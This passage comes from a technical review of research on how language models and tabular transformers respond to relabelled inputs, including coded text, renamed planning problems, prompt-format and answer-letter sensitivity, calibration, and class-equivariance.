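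Huang and colleagues trained their 150-million-parameter model on passages of up to 512 tokens. They compared it with a standard model using perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the log loss in bits and can be read as the number of equally likely options for the next symbol. With a vocabulary of 128 characters, the lexinvariant model was far worse at the start of a passage, but after 511 characters its perplexity was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for the standard model. The gap closed faster on computer code, which has a more regular structure than English. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap closed much more slowly, as expected when the model has to infer the code for many more symbols.

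The remaining difference between perplexities of 3.38 and 2.00 is about 0.76 bits per character, which seems too large for an ideal reader. If a passage contains 50 different characters, not knowing the code adds at most 334 bits to an ideal reader's total loss. A gap of 0.76 bits per character adds up to 388 bits over 512 characters, and the gap was much wider earlier in the passage. The estimate is rough because the perplexities are averages over many passages, but it suggests that some of the loss came from the network's imperfect inference.

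Even so, the network had inferred most of the code. Huang and colleagues applied letter codes to English text and trained a small second network, a probe, to read the true characters from the model's internal activations. They combined the probe's predictions over windows of 100 characters, and in the last window the recovered code had an average precision of 99.6 per cent over 1,000 passages.

The probe also showed how the model's uncertainty changed. In a passage about a man with a "zat", in which "z" stood for "b", the probabilities narrowed to "b", "h", "c" and "m" after a few sentences. Once the wind had blown the "zat" "zackward", "b" became clearly the most likely. In another passage, "c" seemed likely until the word "zight" appeared and the probe switched to "r". A posterior over codes should behave this way. However, a probe can show that information is present in the activations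 without showing that the model uses it to predict.

Ignoring names helps with some tasks. Huang and colleagues tested models on looking up random symbols in a table given in the prompt. Among the character-level models trained on a broad collection of text, the lexinvariant one was right 91.8 per cent of the time and the standard one 48.5 per cent. When the symbols occurred with the same frequencies as in ordinary text, the standard model's score rose to 72.8 per cent. With those frequencies, the standard model trained on Wikipedia beat the lexinvariant one by 75.6 to 63.5 per cent, probably because guessing common letters raised its score. Huang and colleagues do not recommend full lexinvariance for most practical uses, since a prompt would have to establish the meaning of every word in it.

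Networks can also learn to break codes through training on coded text. *ALICE* (2025) presents a transformer that decodes a whole text in a letter code in a single pass. It learned to solve new codes after training on about 10⁻²⁴ of the possible ones, which is only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand codes for a 26-letter alphabet, so it must have learned a general method. Its earlier layers appear to rely on letter frequencies and its later layers on the structure of words, much as people solve such puzzles.

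### Coding the words in ordinary prompts

These networks all had special training or a special design. *ICL Ciphers*, by Fang and colleagues, tests whether ordinary language models can use a code they first see in the prompt. It compares a reversible code, which uses fixed substitutes, with an irreversible one, which uses random substitutes. The codes change only the inputs, and the answers keep their usual names.

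In one of the coded product reviews, "I bought it because of the reviews" becomes "I sink it householder substance Woodward Bean", while the label after the review is still "negative". "Woodward" stands for "the" throughout the prompt, so a model could in principle infer its meaning from how often and where it appears.

Several details of the design make the comparison fairer. Language models tend to do better with common words, so Fang and colleagues sorted the tokens into ten groups by their frequency in Wikipedia and swapped tokens only within a group. They left punctuation unchanged and swapped tokens that begin with a space only with one another. Where they could, they chose examples that contained the same coded tokens as the test question, so that the model had a chance to learn them.

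The experiments used two review datasets (SST-2 for films and Amazon reviews for beauty products), the sentence-completion task HellaSwag, and WinoGrande, in which a model chooses the noun that fills a gap in a sentence. The six models were Llama 3.1 8B, its instruction-tuned version, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 7B, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the accuracy of two of these models, first with the irreversible code and then with the reversible one.

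| Dataset (share of vocabulary coded) | Llama 3.1 8B, 20 examples (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, 50 examples (%) | Llama 3.1 70B, 20 examples (%) | Llama 3.1 70B, 50 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (0.6) | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.5 → 82.6 | 77.7 → 82.0 | 82.0 → 85.7 |
| SST-2 (0.5) | 58.3 → 63.1 | 58.4 → 64.9 | 71.8 → 76.9 | 74.5 → 80.3 |
| HellaSwag (0.3) | 29.7 → 31.9 | 33.1 → 33.9 | 39.6 → 42.2 | 38.5 → 41.6 |
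| WinoGrande (0.1) | 53.7 → 55.5 | 54.3 → 55.5 | 70.1 → 71.4 | 67.4 → 70.8 |

Both models did better with the reversible code in every comparison. With 20 examples, the four smaller models without instruction tuning did better with it in 13 of 16 comparisons, by up to 9.5 points for Qwen2.5 on HellaSwag. They did slightly worse in two and tied in one. The significance tests deserve some caution because a gain of 0.2 points on about a thousand questions counts as highly significant, but the models clearly did better with the reversible code overall.

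The larger model did better with both codes, but the difference between the codes was no larger. Averaged over six prompt lengths from 5 to 50 examples, the gain on Amazon reviews was 7.1 points for the 8B model and 4.1 for the 70B model. On the other three datasets, the 70B model gained slightly more. Instruction tuning also made little difference to the gains. By contrast, larger models followed swapped labels more readily, and instruction-tuned models followed them less readily.

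The irreversible code leaves a lot of information in the prompt, which is one reason for caution about the size of the gain from the reversible code. With 50 examples, Llama 3.1 70B was right on 82 per cent of the Amazon reviews, even though the irreversible code had randomly replaced 60 per cent of the vocabulary. It must have relied largely on the words that remained, which left less room for the reversible code to do better.

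A gain also doesn't prove that a model decodes anything. If "love" is replaced with "today", a model might infer that "today" means "love", or it might only associate "today" with positive reviews. Choosing examples that share coded words with the test question makes this shortcut easier. The gains were largest on the reviews, where single words often reveal the answer, and smallest on WinoGrande, where they rarely do. This pattern fits the shortcut, although WinoGrande also had the smallest share of coded words.

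Fang and colleagues looked for decoding inside Llama 3.1 8B. They coded 30 common words and gave the model 15 reviews containing each one. Just before each occurrence, they read a provisional next-token prediction from the model's intermediate layers and compared the ranks of the original word and its substitute. With the reversible code, the substitute came to rank above the original word in the deeper layers as the prompt went on. With the irreversible code, there was no trend.

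Fang and colleagues describe this evidence as promising but weak. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned to repeat a word it had seen several times in the prompt. Only the reversible code uses the same substitute each time a word appears, so copying would produce the same difference between the codes as decoding would.

### Using a code and being unaffected by it

The difference between the two codes shows that a model uses the pattern in the reversible one. Measuring the relabelling gap requires comparing the reversible code with plain text instead. A model can have both a large gain from the code and a large relabelling gap. The models of Fang and colleagues were clearly not invariant. On Amazon reviews, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell steadily as the reversible code covered more of the vocabulary, although accuracy rose with more examples. The gain from the code was largest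 when the code covered between 40 and 60 per cent of the vocabulary, since a smaller share left little to decode and a much larger one made the reviews too hard to understand.

Much of that fall would probably occur with ideal inference too. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens. If the ten frequency groups are equal in size and the code covers 60 per cent of each, a coded token has about 7,700 possible originals, and identifying the right one takes up to 13 bits. A word that occurs once or twice in 20 short reviews may not provide that much evidence. An ideal reader would often have only a vague idea of the word, perhaps that it is an adjective with a favourable meaning, and would make more mistakes than with plain text.

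Fang and colleagues did not calculate the accuracy of an ideal reader, which would require summing over a vast number of codes under a realistic model of English. The steady fall in accuracy therefore shows that the models are sensitive to the code, but not how much of that sensitivity is excessive. Better evidence comes from tasks where the code removes little or none of the information needed to solve them.

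### Coded language puzzles

Linguistics Olympiad puzzles are close to this ideal. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and contestants must work out the rules and translate new sentences. They don't need to know the language, so replacing its letters should make little difference to someone who reasons only from the examples.

In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) coded 82 such puzzles, with up to six codes for each. The codes had to preserve any relations between letters that the solution depends on. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is "-siz" after "e" or "i" but "-suz" after "o" or "u", because the vowels in each pair sound similar. A code can exchange whole pairs of vowels but must not split them. These codes are therefore admissible relabellings in the sense of *Invariant Learning Dynamics*, with the relations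 between sounds as R. Two International Linguistics Olympiad medallists checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved the puzzles.

The best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles and at most 0.48 on the coded ones. Part of this gap comes from knowledge of the languages. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still answered 8 per cent of the original questions correctly, compared with 2 per cent of the coded ones. In some cases it could already translate the sentence, for example from English into Welsh. The gap also tended to be larger for languages with more text available for training. In a Bayesian model, an asymmetric prior would properly produce this part of the gap, because knowledge of Welsh is a legitimate advantage in a puzzle about Welsh.

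Memorised answers probably don't explain the whole gap, because it persisted on 2025 puzzles that had not yet been published. In a randomised trial with 172 participants and six fairly easy puzzles, people also scored 5.7 per cent lower on the coded versions, probably because the spellings looked less familiar. A gap of a few points is therefore not unique to language models. The models' gap was larger, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the models worked on all 82 puzzles and often knew the languages.

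### Coded planning problems

Planning problems allow a stricter test of relabelling, because the prompt can state the rules completely. A problem lists the objects, the possible actions with their conditions and effects, the starting situation and the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, and a program can check whether it is valid. Names such as "truck" and "drive" do not affect a plan's validity. The prompts describe the task instead of teaching it through examples, so this tests relabelling but not in-context learning in the strict sense.

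Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models 360 new planning problems of eight kinds and then replaced the names of all actions, objects and relations with random strings. They compared the models with conventional planning programs. The strongest of these, Scorpion Maidu, uses only the formal structure of a problem, so the renaming does not change its score.

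| Solver | Solved with original names | Solved with random names | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0 |

Uncertainty about the task cannot justify these gaps, because the rules determine which plans are valid. A solver with unlimited time would do equally well with any names. Familiar names can still help a solver with limited time, since words like "block" and "stack" bring to mind strategies that have worked on similar problems. Using them this way is sensible, but it saves computation and adds no evidence about which plans are valid. If the stated Bayesian model takes the rules as given, these gaps count as implementation-level leakage.

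This gap was small for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In its written reasoning, the model consistently identified four of the eight problem types despite the random names, for example by recognising that a puzzle about pushing things around a grid was Sokoban. It never identified the other four. On those four types, it solved only seven fewer problems in total with random names than with the original ones, so its success did not depend on recognising them. Some of the changes must also be due to chance, since it solved four more transport problems with random names.

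Accuracy alone understates Gemini 3.1 Pro's sensitivity to names, though. The model kept most of its accuracy on the coded problems by writing substantially more reasoning, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the relations in block-stacking problems step by step. The shortest solutions stayed the same, but the share of valid plans from a language model fell from 67.5 per cent with the original names to 40.0 per cent with every relation renamed. The model always attempted a plan. The additional failures came from malformed actions and actions whose conditions were not met, both of which broke rules stated in the prompt.

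## Changing the layout and the answer symbols

Encoding the words of film reviews makes them hard to read, but changing the layout alters only the text and formatting around them. Anyone who knows that "REVIEW -" stands for "Review:" can convert either version of the prompt into the other, so both contain the same evidence about the task. Asking for 1 or 2 instead of A or B is reversible in the same way.

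Some layout changes lose information. Reviews contain commas, so separating examples with commas can make it unclear where one ends, and putting the whole prompt in lower case makes "US" and "us" identical. Even a reversible change may not strictly be a relabelling, because deleting a space can make a model split the text into different tokens. As with rare words, though, a Bayesian prediction stays the same if the new layout is equally unusual under every hypothesis.

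With a prior learned from text, predictions might depend on the layout. Suppose a model is trained on answer keys, which are right 95 per cent of the time, and forum posts, which are right 60 per cent of the time, and assigns the two sources equal prior probability. One layout is four times as common in answer keys as in posts, and for another the ratio is reversed. Before any examples, the correct answer has a probability of 0.88 in the first layout and 0.67 in the second. After five correct examples, these probabilities rise to 0.94 and 0.85.

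This gap is reasonable, and it shrinks with more examples. It affects only confidence, since the correct answer remains the most probable in both layouts. The layout could change accuracy only if it favoured one answer over another, which is harder to justify.

### Formatting in 2023

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found large changes in accuracy when they changed only the format of prompts. They wrote a grammar in which each field of a prompt has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. The grammar varies the separators, spacing, capitalisation and numbering but keeps the words. For each of 53 tasks (34 classification and 19 multiple-choice), they drew 10 equivalent formats at random, kept the examples and their order fixed, and measured the spread, which is the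 accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

Across Llama 2 and Falcon models, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, for Llama 2 13B, was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56 over a larger set of 320 formats. The spread tends to grow with the number of formats, so figures from different studies are not directly comparable.

In a task with four possible labels, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the errors made with the colons were systematic. The model may have given the same uncommon label to almost every passage.

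A learned prior explains these results poorly. The spread did not shrink with more examples, at least over a short range. For Llama 2 70B, a quarter of the tasks had a spread of at least 29 points with one example and at least 31 with five. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, although models trained on similar text should have broadly similar priors.

Sclar and colleagues also made two small changes to a format in succession. If each choice of separator or spacing had its own fixed effect, both changes would change accuracy in the same direction about half the time. This happened in about a third of cases, the rate expected if the accuracies of the three formats were unrelated. Sampling noise could explain part of this result, because each format was tested on only 250 items.

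### Letters and positions

In a multiple-choice question, a model that favours the first option may prefer the letter A or the first position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate these preferences. They tested 20 models on three benchmarks, including the 57-subject MMLU. Moving every correct answer to A raised Llama 30B's MMLU score from 53.1 to 68.2 per cent, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2 per cent.

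They measured the imbalance as the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters that label the correct answer. The table shows their results for GPT-3.5.

| Option symbols | Imbalance on MMLU (points) | Imbalance on ARC-Challenge (points) | Accuracy on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 3.3 | 67.2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 in order | 3.8 | 2.1 | 65.8 |
| Letters in shuffled order | 5.1 | 3.7 | 63.9 |
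| No letters | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66.7 |

Shuffling the letters, which breaks the link between letter and position, did not remove the imbalance, but removing the letters almost eliminated it. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a preference for particular letters is a main cause, while the effect of position is irregular. But removing the letters changed the task, because GPT-3.5 then had to write out the whole option. Some Llama 2 models became slightly more imbalanced without letters.

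By contrast, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that an option's position mattered more than its letter when three models saw the answer options for legal questions but not the questions themselves. The relative importance of position and letter probably varies with the model and the task.

Zheng and colleagues found no consistent preference for one answer letter among Llama models of different sizes trained on the same text. A preference for C would be reasonable if exam writers put the correct answer there more often, but if that were the only cause, the models should have shared the preference.

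### Newer models

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, tried 30 alternatives for the character between examples and changed nothing else. On MMLU, the spread in scores was 16 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 18 to 29 points for three smaller open models. GPT-4o scored 78.6 per cent with "@" and 33.0 with "?", but its average was 69.3, so the worst result was unusual. On ARC-Challenge, the open models' spreads were only 2 to 10 points.

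Stating the separator at the start of the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on CommonsenseQA from 29.9 to 57.8 per cent, but added only 5 points on ARC-Challenge. A Bayesian model that was uncertain where the examples ended would also benefit from this information, but it should be able to infer a distinctive separator after seeing it a few times. Su and colleagues found that large differences persisted as the number of examples rose from two to ten. In a task with arbitrary labels, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy varied between 20 and 80 per cent depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples. Spaces also occur within the examples, which complicates this comparison.

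Frontier models appear to handle some layout changes better. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and gave no examples. The most harmful padding lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 1.9 points and GPT-5's, with minimal reasoning, by 0.8 points. Six open-weight models lost 5 to 22 points. Typos and other changes to words lowered the two frontier models' scores more, by 6.5 and 9.3 points, but many of these changes are not reversible. Both models date from 2025, so their successors may behave differently.

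The strictest recent test, in *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), changes only the option symbols and keeps the options and their order fixed. The study covers models that take images as well as text. One model changed 2 per cent of its answers when numbers replaced the letters and 14 per cent when the letters ran in reverse order. Two others changed less than 3.1 per cent in either case. Qwen3.8-27B changed more than 21 per cent in both, yet its accuracy rose slightly because more answers became correct than became wrong. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this sensitivity.

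### When the scoring is at fault

A change of format can also lower a model's score without making its answers worse. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, asked four models for answers in five formats. The average spread in score across formats was 2.4 points for Qwen2.5 72B and 76.3 for Phi-4. When Mehta asked for JSON, a structured data format, Phi-4 usually put formatting marks around its answer, so the scoring program could read only 2.8 per cent of its JSON outputs and marked the rest wrong. Across all models, tasks and formats, accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the share of readable answers. Mehta also limited outputs to 24 tokens, which may have cut off some answers in the format that asked for reasoning first.

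Many experiments avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers instead of reading the model's output. Sclar and colleagues mostly used this method, so unreadable answers cannot explain their main results. With this method, 11 per cent of single formatting changes altered accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 24 per cent when they checked the written output.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem that comparing probabilities introduces. A language model divides probability among all the ways of expressing an answer, but a multiple-choice question usually lists only one of them. The paper's example asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the correct option is "whirlpool bath". The probabilities below are invented.

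| Answer | Probability after the question | Probability after "the answer is:" alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathtub (correct but not listed) | 0.60 | 0.006 | 100 |
| Whirlpool bath (correct option) | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Puddle (wrong option) | 0.03 | 0.003 | 10 |

The model gives some kind of bath a probability of at least 0.61, but choosing the most probable of the listed options gives "puddle". The error comes from treating the probability of a phrase as the probability of its meaning. People rarely write "whirlpool bath", so even a perfect Bayesian model of text would give it a low probability, and the error is therefore not implementation-level leakage.

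Holtzman and colleagues therefore divide each option's probability by its probability after a short neutral phrase. "Whirlpool bath" then scores highest, as the last column shows. The division raised the largest GPT-3 model's score on one science benchmark from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent, but lowered its score on HellaSwag from 57.6 to 53.5 per cent.

They also tested the explanation directly by reversing sentences. "The bar closed because it was 3 AM" became "It was 3 AM so the bar closed", and they scored the ending, which was the same for every option, so different endings could not compete. They concluded that competition was the main reason for poor scores with raw probabilities, but the evidence is mixed. Raw probabilities did better on the reversed sentences at four of the eight model sizes, worse at three and equally well at one. The less natural wording may have hidden some of the benefit.

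*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition cannot change the chosen answer if the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. If A has a probability of 0.60 and B has 0.35, the remaining 0.05 is too small to close the gap of 0.25. After several labelled examples, most of the probability should fall on the labels, so competition probably explains little of the sensitivity to swapped label words.

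### Judging answers by meaning

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and answer symbols. When answers were scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the written answers had the right meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Human judgements agreed closely with those of the judging model.

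That is strong evidence that scoring can exaggerate sensitivity, but individual answers can still change when the average is stable. Human judges gave Gemma 2's answers the same verdict under all 12 templates for 86 per cent of sampled ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52 per cent of sampled questions from the harder GPQA benchmark.

The comparison also changes what the experiment measures. *Look at the Text* (2024) notes that earlier work on selection bias examined only the probability of the first token, not the answer a model writes out. The Bayesian account is about first-token probabilities, which may still depend on the format even when the written answers are stable.

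### Dividing out a label's baseline

Calibration methods correct the probabilities themselves. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) starts from Bayes' rule, which makes the probability of a label given a review proportional to p(review | label) × p(label). The examples in a prompt can distort p(label), the label's baseline probability. With four film reviews as examples, GPT-2 XL ranked a random favourable review above a random unfavourable one more than 95 per cent of the time on average. Its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, rarely reached 0.8 and varied much more between prompts than the ranking did. The model separated the two kinds of review well, but its threshold between "positive" and "negative" was wrong.

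The remedy is to divide each label's probability by its baseline, or equivalently to subtract the logarithm of the baseline from the label's log probability, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for a complaint, but a baseline of 0.9 for an average review. The ratios are 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 for "positive" and 0.3/0.1 = 3 for "negative", so after rescaling, "negative" has a probability of 0.79.

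An earlier method, contextual calibration, estimates the baseline by giving the model an empty input such as "N/A". *Generative Calibration* objects that the model may associate "N/A" with one of the labels. It instead has the model write 100 reviews in the style of the prompt and averages the label probabilities over them. This raised F1 by up to 27 points compared with no calibration.

In Bayesian terms, dividing by the baseline replaces the model's prior over labels with a uniform one. This helps when the test contains equal numbers of each label, but discards useful information when one label is more common.

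Zheng and colleagues use the same idea for answer letters. They assume that a letter's probability is proportional to a fixed preference for that letter times a judgement of the option's content. They estimate the preference from a small share of the questions and divide it out of the rest. If the assumption were exactly right, the corrected answers would not depend on the order of the options.

In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) tested such corrections on 41 open-weight models or model versions and 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so each option appeared once under every letter. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes. The skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters. A common measure of bias, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers,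 equals the flip rate multiplied by the skew.

Very different models can therefore have the same bias score. Suppose one model flips on 40 per cent of four-option questions. On those questions, it answers A 40 per cent of the time and each other letter 20 per cent of the time. Another model flips on 8 per cent of questions and always answers A on those. Both have a score of 0.035.

Dividing out the letter preference reduced the skew but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Combining each ordering with its reverse removed about a third of the flips, although sometimes by settling on a wrong answer. Flips were most common when the top two options had similar probabilities, where even a slight preference can decide the answer. But the division by Ok and colleagues would have removed a fixed preference for a letter or position, so most of the flips must come from preferences that vary from question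 to question.

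## Tests in which the correct Bayesian answer is known

When a language model's answers change with the label words, it is hard to rule out that the words carried information. Researchers can rule it out by setting a symmetric prior themselves. If the likelihood is also symmetric, the correct relabelling gap is zero, and any remaining gap is implementation-level leakage.

The cleanest way to test a model against a known Bayesian answer is to train a network only on data drawn from a chosen prior. Researchers can avoid training by giving an existing language model a problem with a textbook answer, such as predicting coin flips, but they then have less control because the model may have its own prior.

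### A network trained on synthetic tables

TabPFN is a transformer that predicts a missing entry in a table. For example, a user might give it chemical measurements of a hundred wines, each labelled with a number for its variety, and ask for the variety of another wine. It learns the task from those rows without changing its weights, so this is in-context learning with a table instead of a text prompt.

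In *TabPFN*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) trained a network on about nine million synthetic tables. A program generated each table's rows from a randomly drawn causal model or neural network, with simpler ones more likely. The network was trained to minimise log loss when predicting the classes of some rows from the others. As in Agarwal and colleagues' argument, the prediction with the lowest expected log loss is the posterior predictive. The prior here is the program that generated the tables, which anyone can inspect.

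The program uses an extra step to treat the class numbers symmetrically. It first gives each row a continuous value, cuts the range of values into intervals and numbers the intervals in order. These numbers carry information, because classes 0 and 1 are always neighbours, so the program then shuffles the numbers. If every order is equally likely, a table has the same prior probability as any renumbered version of it.

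Even so, the trained network is not equivariant. In *EquiTabPFN*, Arbel, Salinas and Hutter (2025) gave it nine points on a grid, each with its own class. Renumbering the classes visibly moved the network's decision boundaries.

Hollmann and colleagues had foreseen this problem and expected a larger network or longer training to solve it. Arbel and colleagues used 512 tables drawn from the prior to check the effect of training. The share of predictions that changed when they renumbered the classes fell slowly as training went on but did not reach zero.

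### The equivariance gap

A network that depends on class numbers pays for it in log loss, and Arbel and colleagues define a quantity that measures the cost. Let D be a table, including the measurements in the new row, and let f(y | D) be the probability that the network gives class y. A renumbering σ turns these into σD and σy. The symmetrised predictor f̄ runs the network on every renumbered version of the table, translates the answers back and averages them:

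f̄(y | D) = average over all σ of f(σy | σD)

If L is the expected log loss on tables drawn from the prior, the equivariance gap is

E(f) = L(f) − L(f̄)

Arbel and colleagues prove that this gap is never negative if renumbering the classes does not change the probability of a table, and if the loss does not depend on how the classes are numbered and is convex in the prediction. The shuffle ensures the first condition. Log loss meets the second because it is −log of the probability given to the correct class, and −log is convex.

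The proof starts by renumbering every table at random. By the first assumption this leaves the expected loss unchanged, so L(f) is also the expected value of

average over all σ of −log f(σy | σD)

where y is the correct class. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Applied to −log, it gives

−log(average over all σ of f(σy | σD)) ≤ average over all σ of −log f(σy | σD)

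The left side is the log loss of f̄ on this table. Averaging both sides over tables gives L(f̄) ≤ L(f). Because −log is strictly convex, the two losses are equal only if the network gives the correct class the same probability under every numbering.

Without a symmetric prior, the gap can be negative. In the two-hypothesis model of the film reviews, the correct answer has a probability of 0.90 with the usual labels and 0.60 with the swapped ones. Averaging the two would lower the first figure to 0.75, which would be a mistake if nearly all real prompts use the usual labels.

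Some real tables also break the assumption because their class numbers have a meaningful order, such as a scale from mild to severe. Arbel and colleagues found this in 5 of the 86 datasets they surveyed. A sensible prior for such a table would not be symmetric, although TabPFN's prior still is.

### An example with two classes

Suppose the correct posterior predictive gives class A a probability of 0.75 and class B a probability of 0.25. A network gives A a probability of 0.85 when A is labelled 0, but only 0.55 when A is labelled 1. Both times, it gives the class labelled 0 more probability than the correct answer does.

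| Prediction | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL divergence from the correct answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Network, with A as class 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.049 |
| Network, with A as class 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.124 |
| Average of the two | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.009 |

The network's mean error over the two numberings is 0.086 bits, and the error of the averaged prediction is 0.009 bits. The difference, 0.077 bits, is the equivariance gap for this table, so about 90 per cent of the error depends on the labels. The remaining 0.009 bits arise because the network underestimates A overall, which renumbering cannot correct.

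Choosing a numbering at random is worse than averaging. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) describes a network that draws a random stored vector for each label, much as the lexinvariant model of Huang and colleagues does for each token. The paper proves that renumbering the labels does not change how likely each answer is. But in the example, a random choice between the two numberings would still have an expected error of 0.086 bits.

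Equivariance also does not guarantee a correct prediction. A network that always gave both classes a probability of 0.5 would be perfectly equivariant, but its error here would be 0.19 bits, larger than the error of either answer in the table.

No predictor, including f̄, has a lower expected loss than the exact posterior predictive. The equivariance gap therefore cannot exceed the network's total extra loss compared with the exact answer. If a network is very close to the exact answer on average, it cannot depend much on the labels, even if nobody has tested it with different ones.

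### Fewer passes than q!

Full averaging runs the network once for each of the q! ways to number q classes, which takes two passes for two classes and 3,628,800 for ten. Averaging over a random sample of N numberings approximates the full average with an error proportional to 1/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many passes.

Hollmann and colleagues average TabPFN's predictions over 32 passes. On 18 datasets, this improved its mean rank for log loss among eight methods from 4.1 to 3.0. The passes also reorder the columns and sometimes rescale the data, so renumbering the classes may account for only part of the improvement.

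In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined three newer networks of this kind: TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra. None is equivariant to renumbering the classes by construction. The order of the classes affects their predictions through the vectors that represent the labels and through an output layer with a fixed place for each class number. If the prior is symmetric, a class number means nothing outside its own table, so any change in a prediction caused by the order of the classes is an error of computation.

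Biloš and colleagues remove these errors completely with less computation. They run the network once for each class to predict whether the new row belongs to that class or to any of the others, then combine the predictions. Renumbering the classes only changes the order of the runs, so the result is exactly equivariant after q passes instead of q!. Benchmark accuracy did not change. The method is not exact Bayesian inference, though, because each run merges all the other classes into one, which can lose evidence.

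### Building the symmetry into the network

EquiTabPFN, a network designed by Arbel and colleagues, needs only one pass. It applies the same weights to every class and compares the classes using attention, so renumbering the classes in the input only renumbers them in the output.

EquiTabPFN's practical gain over the original TabPFN was small. On 76 datasets with at most ten classes, EquiTabPFN had a mean accuracy of 83.7 per cent and TabPFN 83.4, each with a standard error of 0.6 points. Both had a mean AUC (the chance of ranking a random member of a class above a random non-member) of 0.889. EquiTabPFN needed about seven times as much computation as TabPFN on a table with ten classes.

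The training prior mattered much more. TabPFNv2, which is not equivariant but was trained on an improved prior, scored 85.7 per cent on the same datasets. The same design scored 80.8 per cent when Arbel and colleagues retrained it on the older public prior.

EquiTabPFN's advantage was larger on ten datasets with more than ten classes, where it scored 77.0 per cent and the original TabPFN scored 73.9, each with a standard error of about two points. This comparison does not isolate the benefit of symmetry, because the original network cannot handle more than ten classes in a single pass and has to split the problem up.

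Removing a provable error improves accuracy only slightly, which does not contradict the proof. The proof concerns log loss on tables from the training prior and compares a network with its own average, whereas the benchmarks count correct answers on real tables and compare separately trained networks. In the two-class example, the network ranks A first under both numberings, so averaging would remove 90 per cent of its error without changing any answers.

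Biloš and colleagues got a similar result when they retrained an older network, TabICLv1, with an output layer that treats all classes alike. Its accuracy was 82.6 per cent, compared with 82.9 for the ordinary version. On these benchmarks, symmetry seems to reduce accuracy very little, but it does not improve it.

A more recent network is only partly equivariant. *TabPFN-3* (2026), from the company Prior Labs, describes a final layer that compares the new row with the training rows and takes a weighted average of their classes. This step treats all class numbers alike, but the earlier layers use a separate learned vector for each of up to 160 class numbers, so renumbering the classes can change the weight each training row gets. Like earlier versions, TabPFN-3 also averages its predictions over several rearranged copies of the table.

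### Small transformers with a specified source

Simple data sources allow an exact comparison with the Bayesian prediction, whereas nobody can calculate the exact posterior predictive for tables of realistic data. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers on random sequences from sources they had specified and calculated the Bayesian prediction for each source.

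In the simplest case, the tokens are coin tosses written as zeros and ones. One network learned from coins that gave a one with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and another from coins with every possible bias. Both priors stay the same when zeros and ones are swapped. On coins from the narrower prior, knowing that prior should save 2.290 bits over 256 predictions, and the first network did better than the second by 2.293 bits. Feder and Urbanke did not swap the two outcomes in this test, but because the agreement is so close, any difference in how the networks treat them is probably small.

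They did change the names in a harder test. Each of 64 symbols stood for one of eight suits paired with one of eight ranks, as on a playing card. The next suit depended only on the current suit, and the next rank only on the current rank. Every training sequence used the same table of symbols and pairs, so a network could learn the table once and rely on it.

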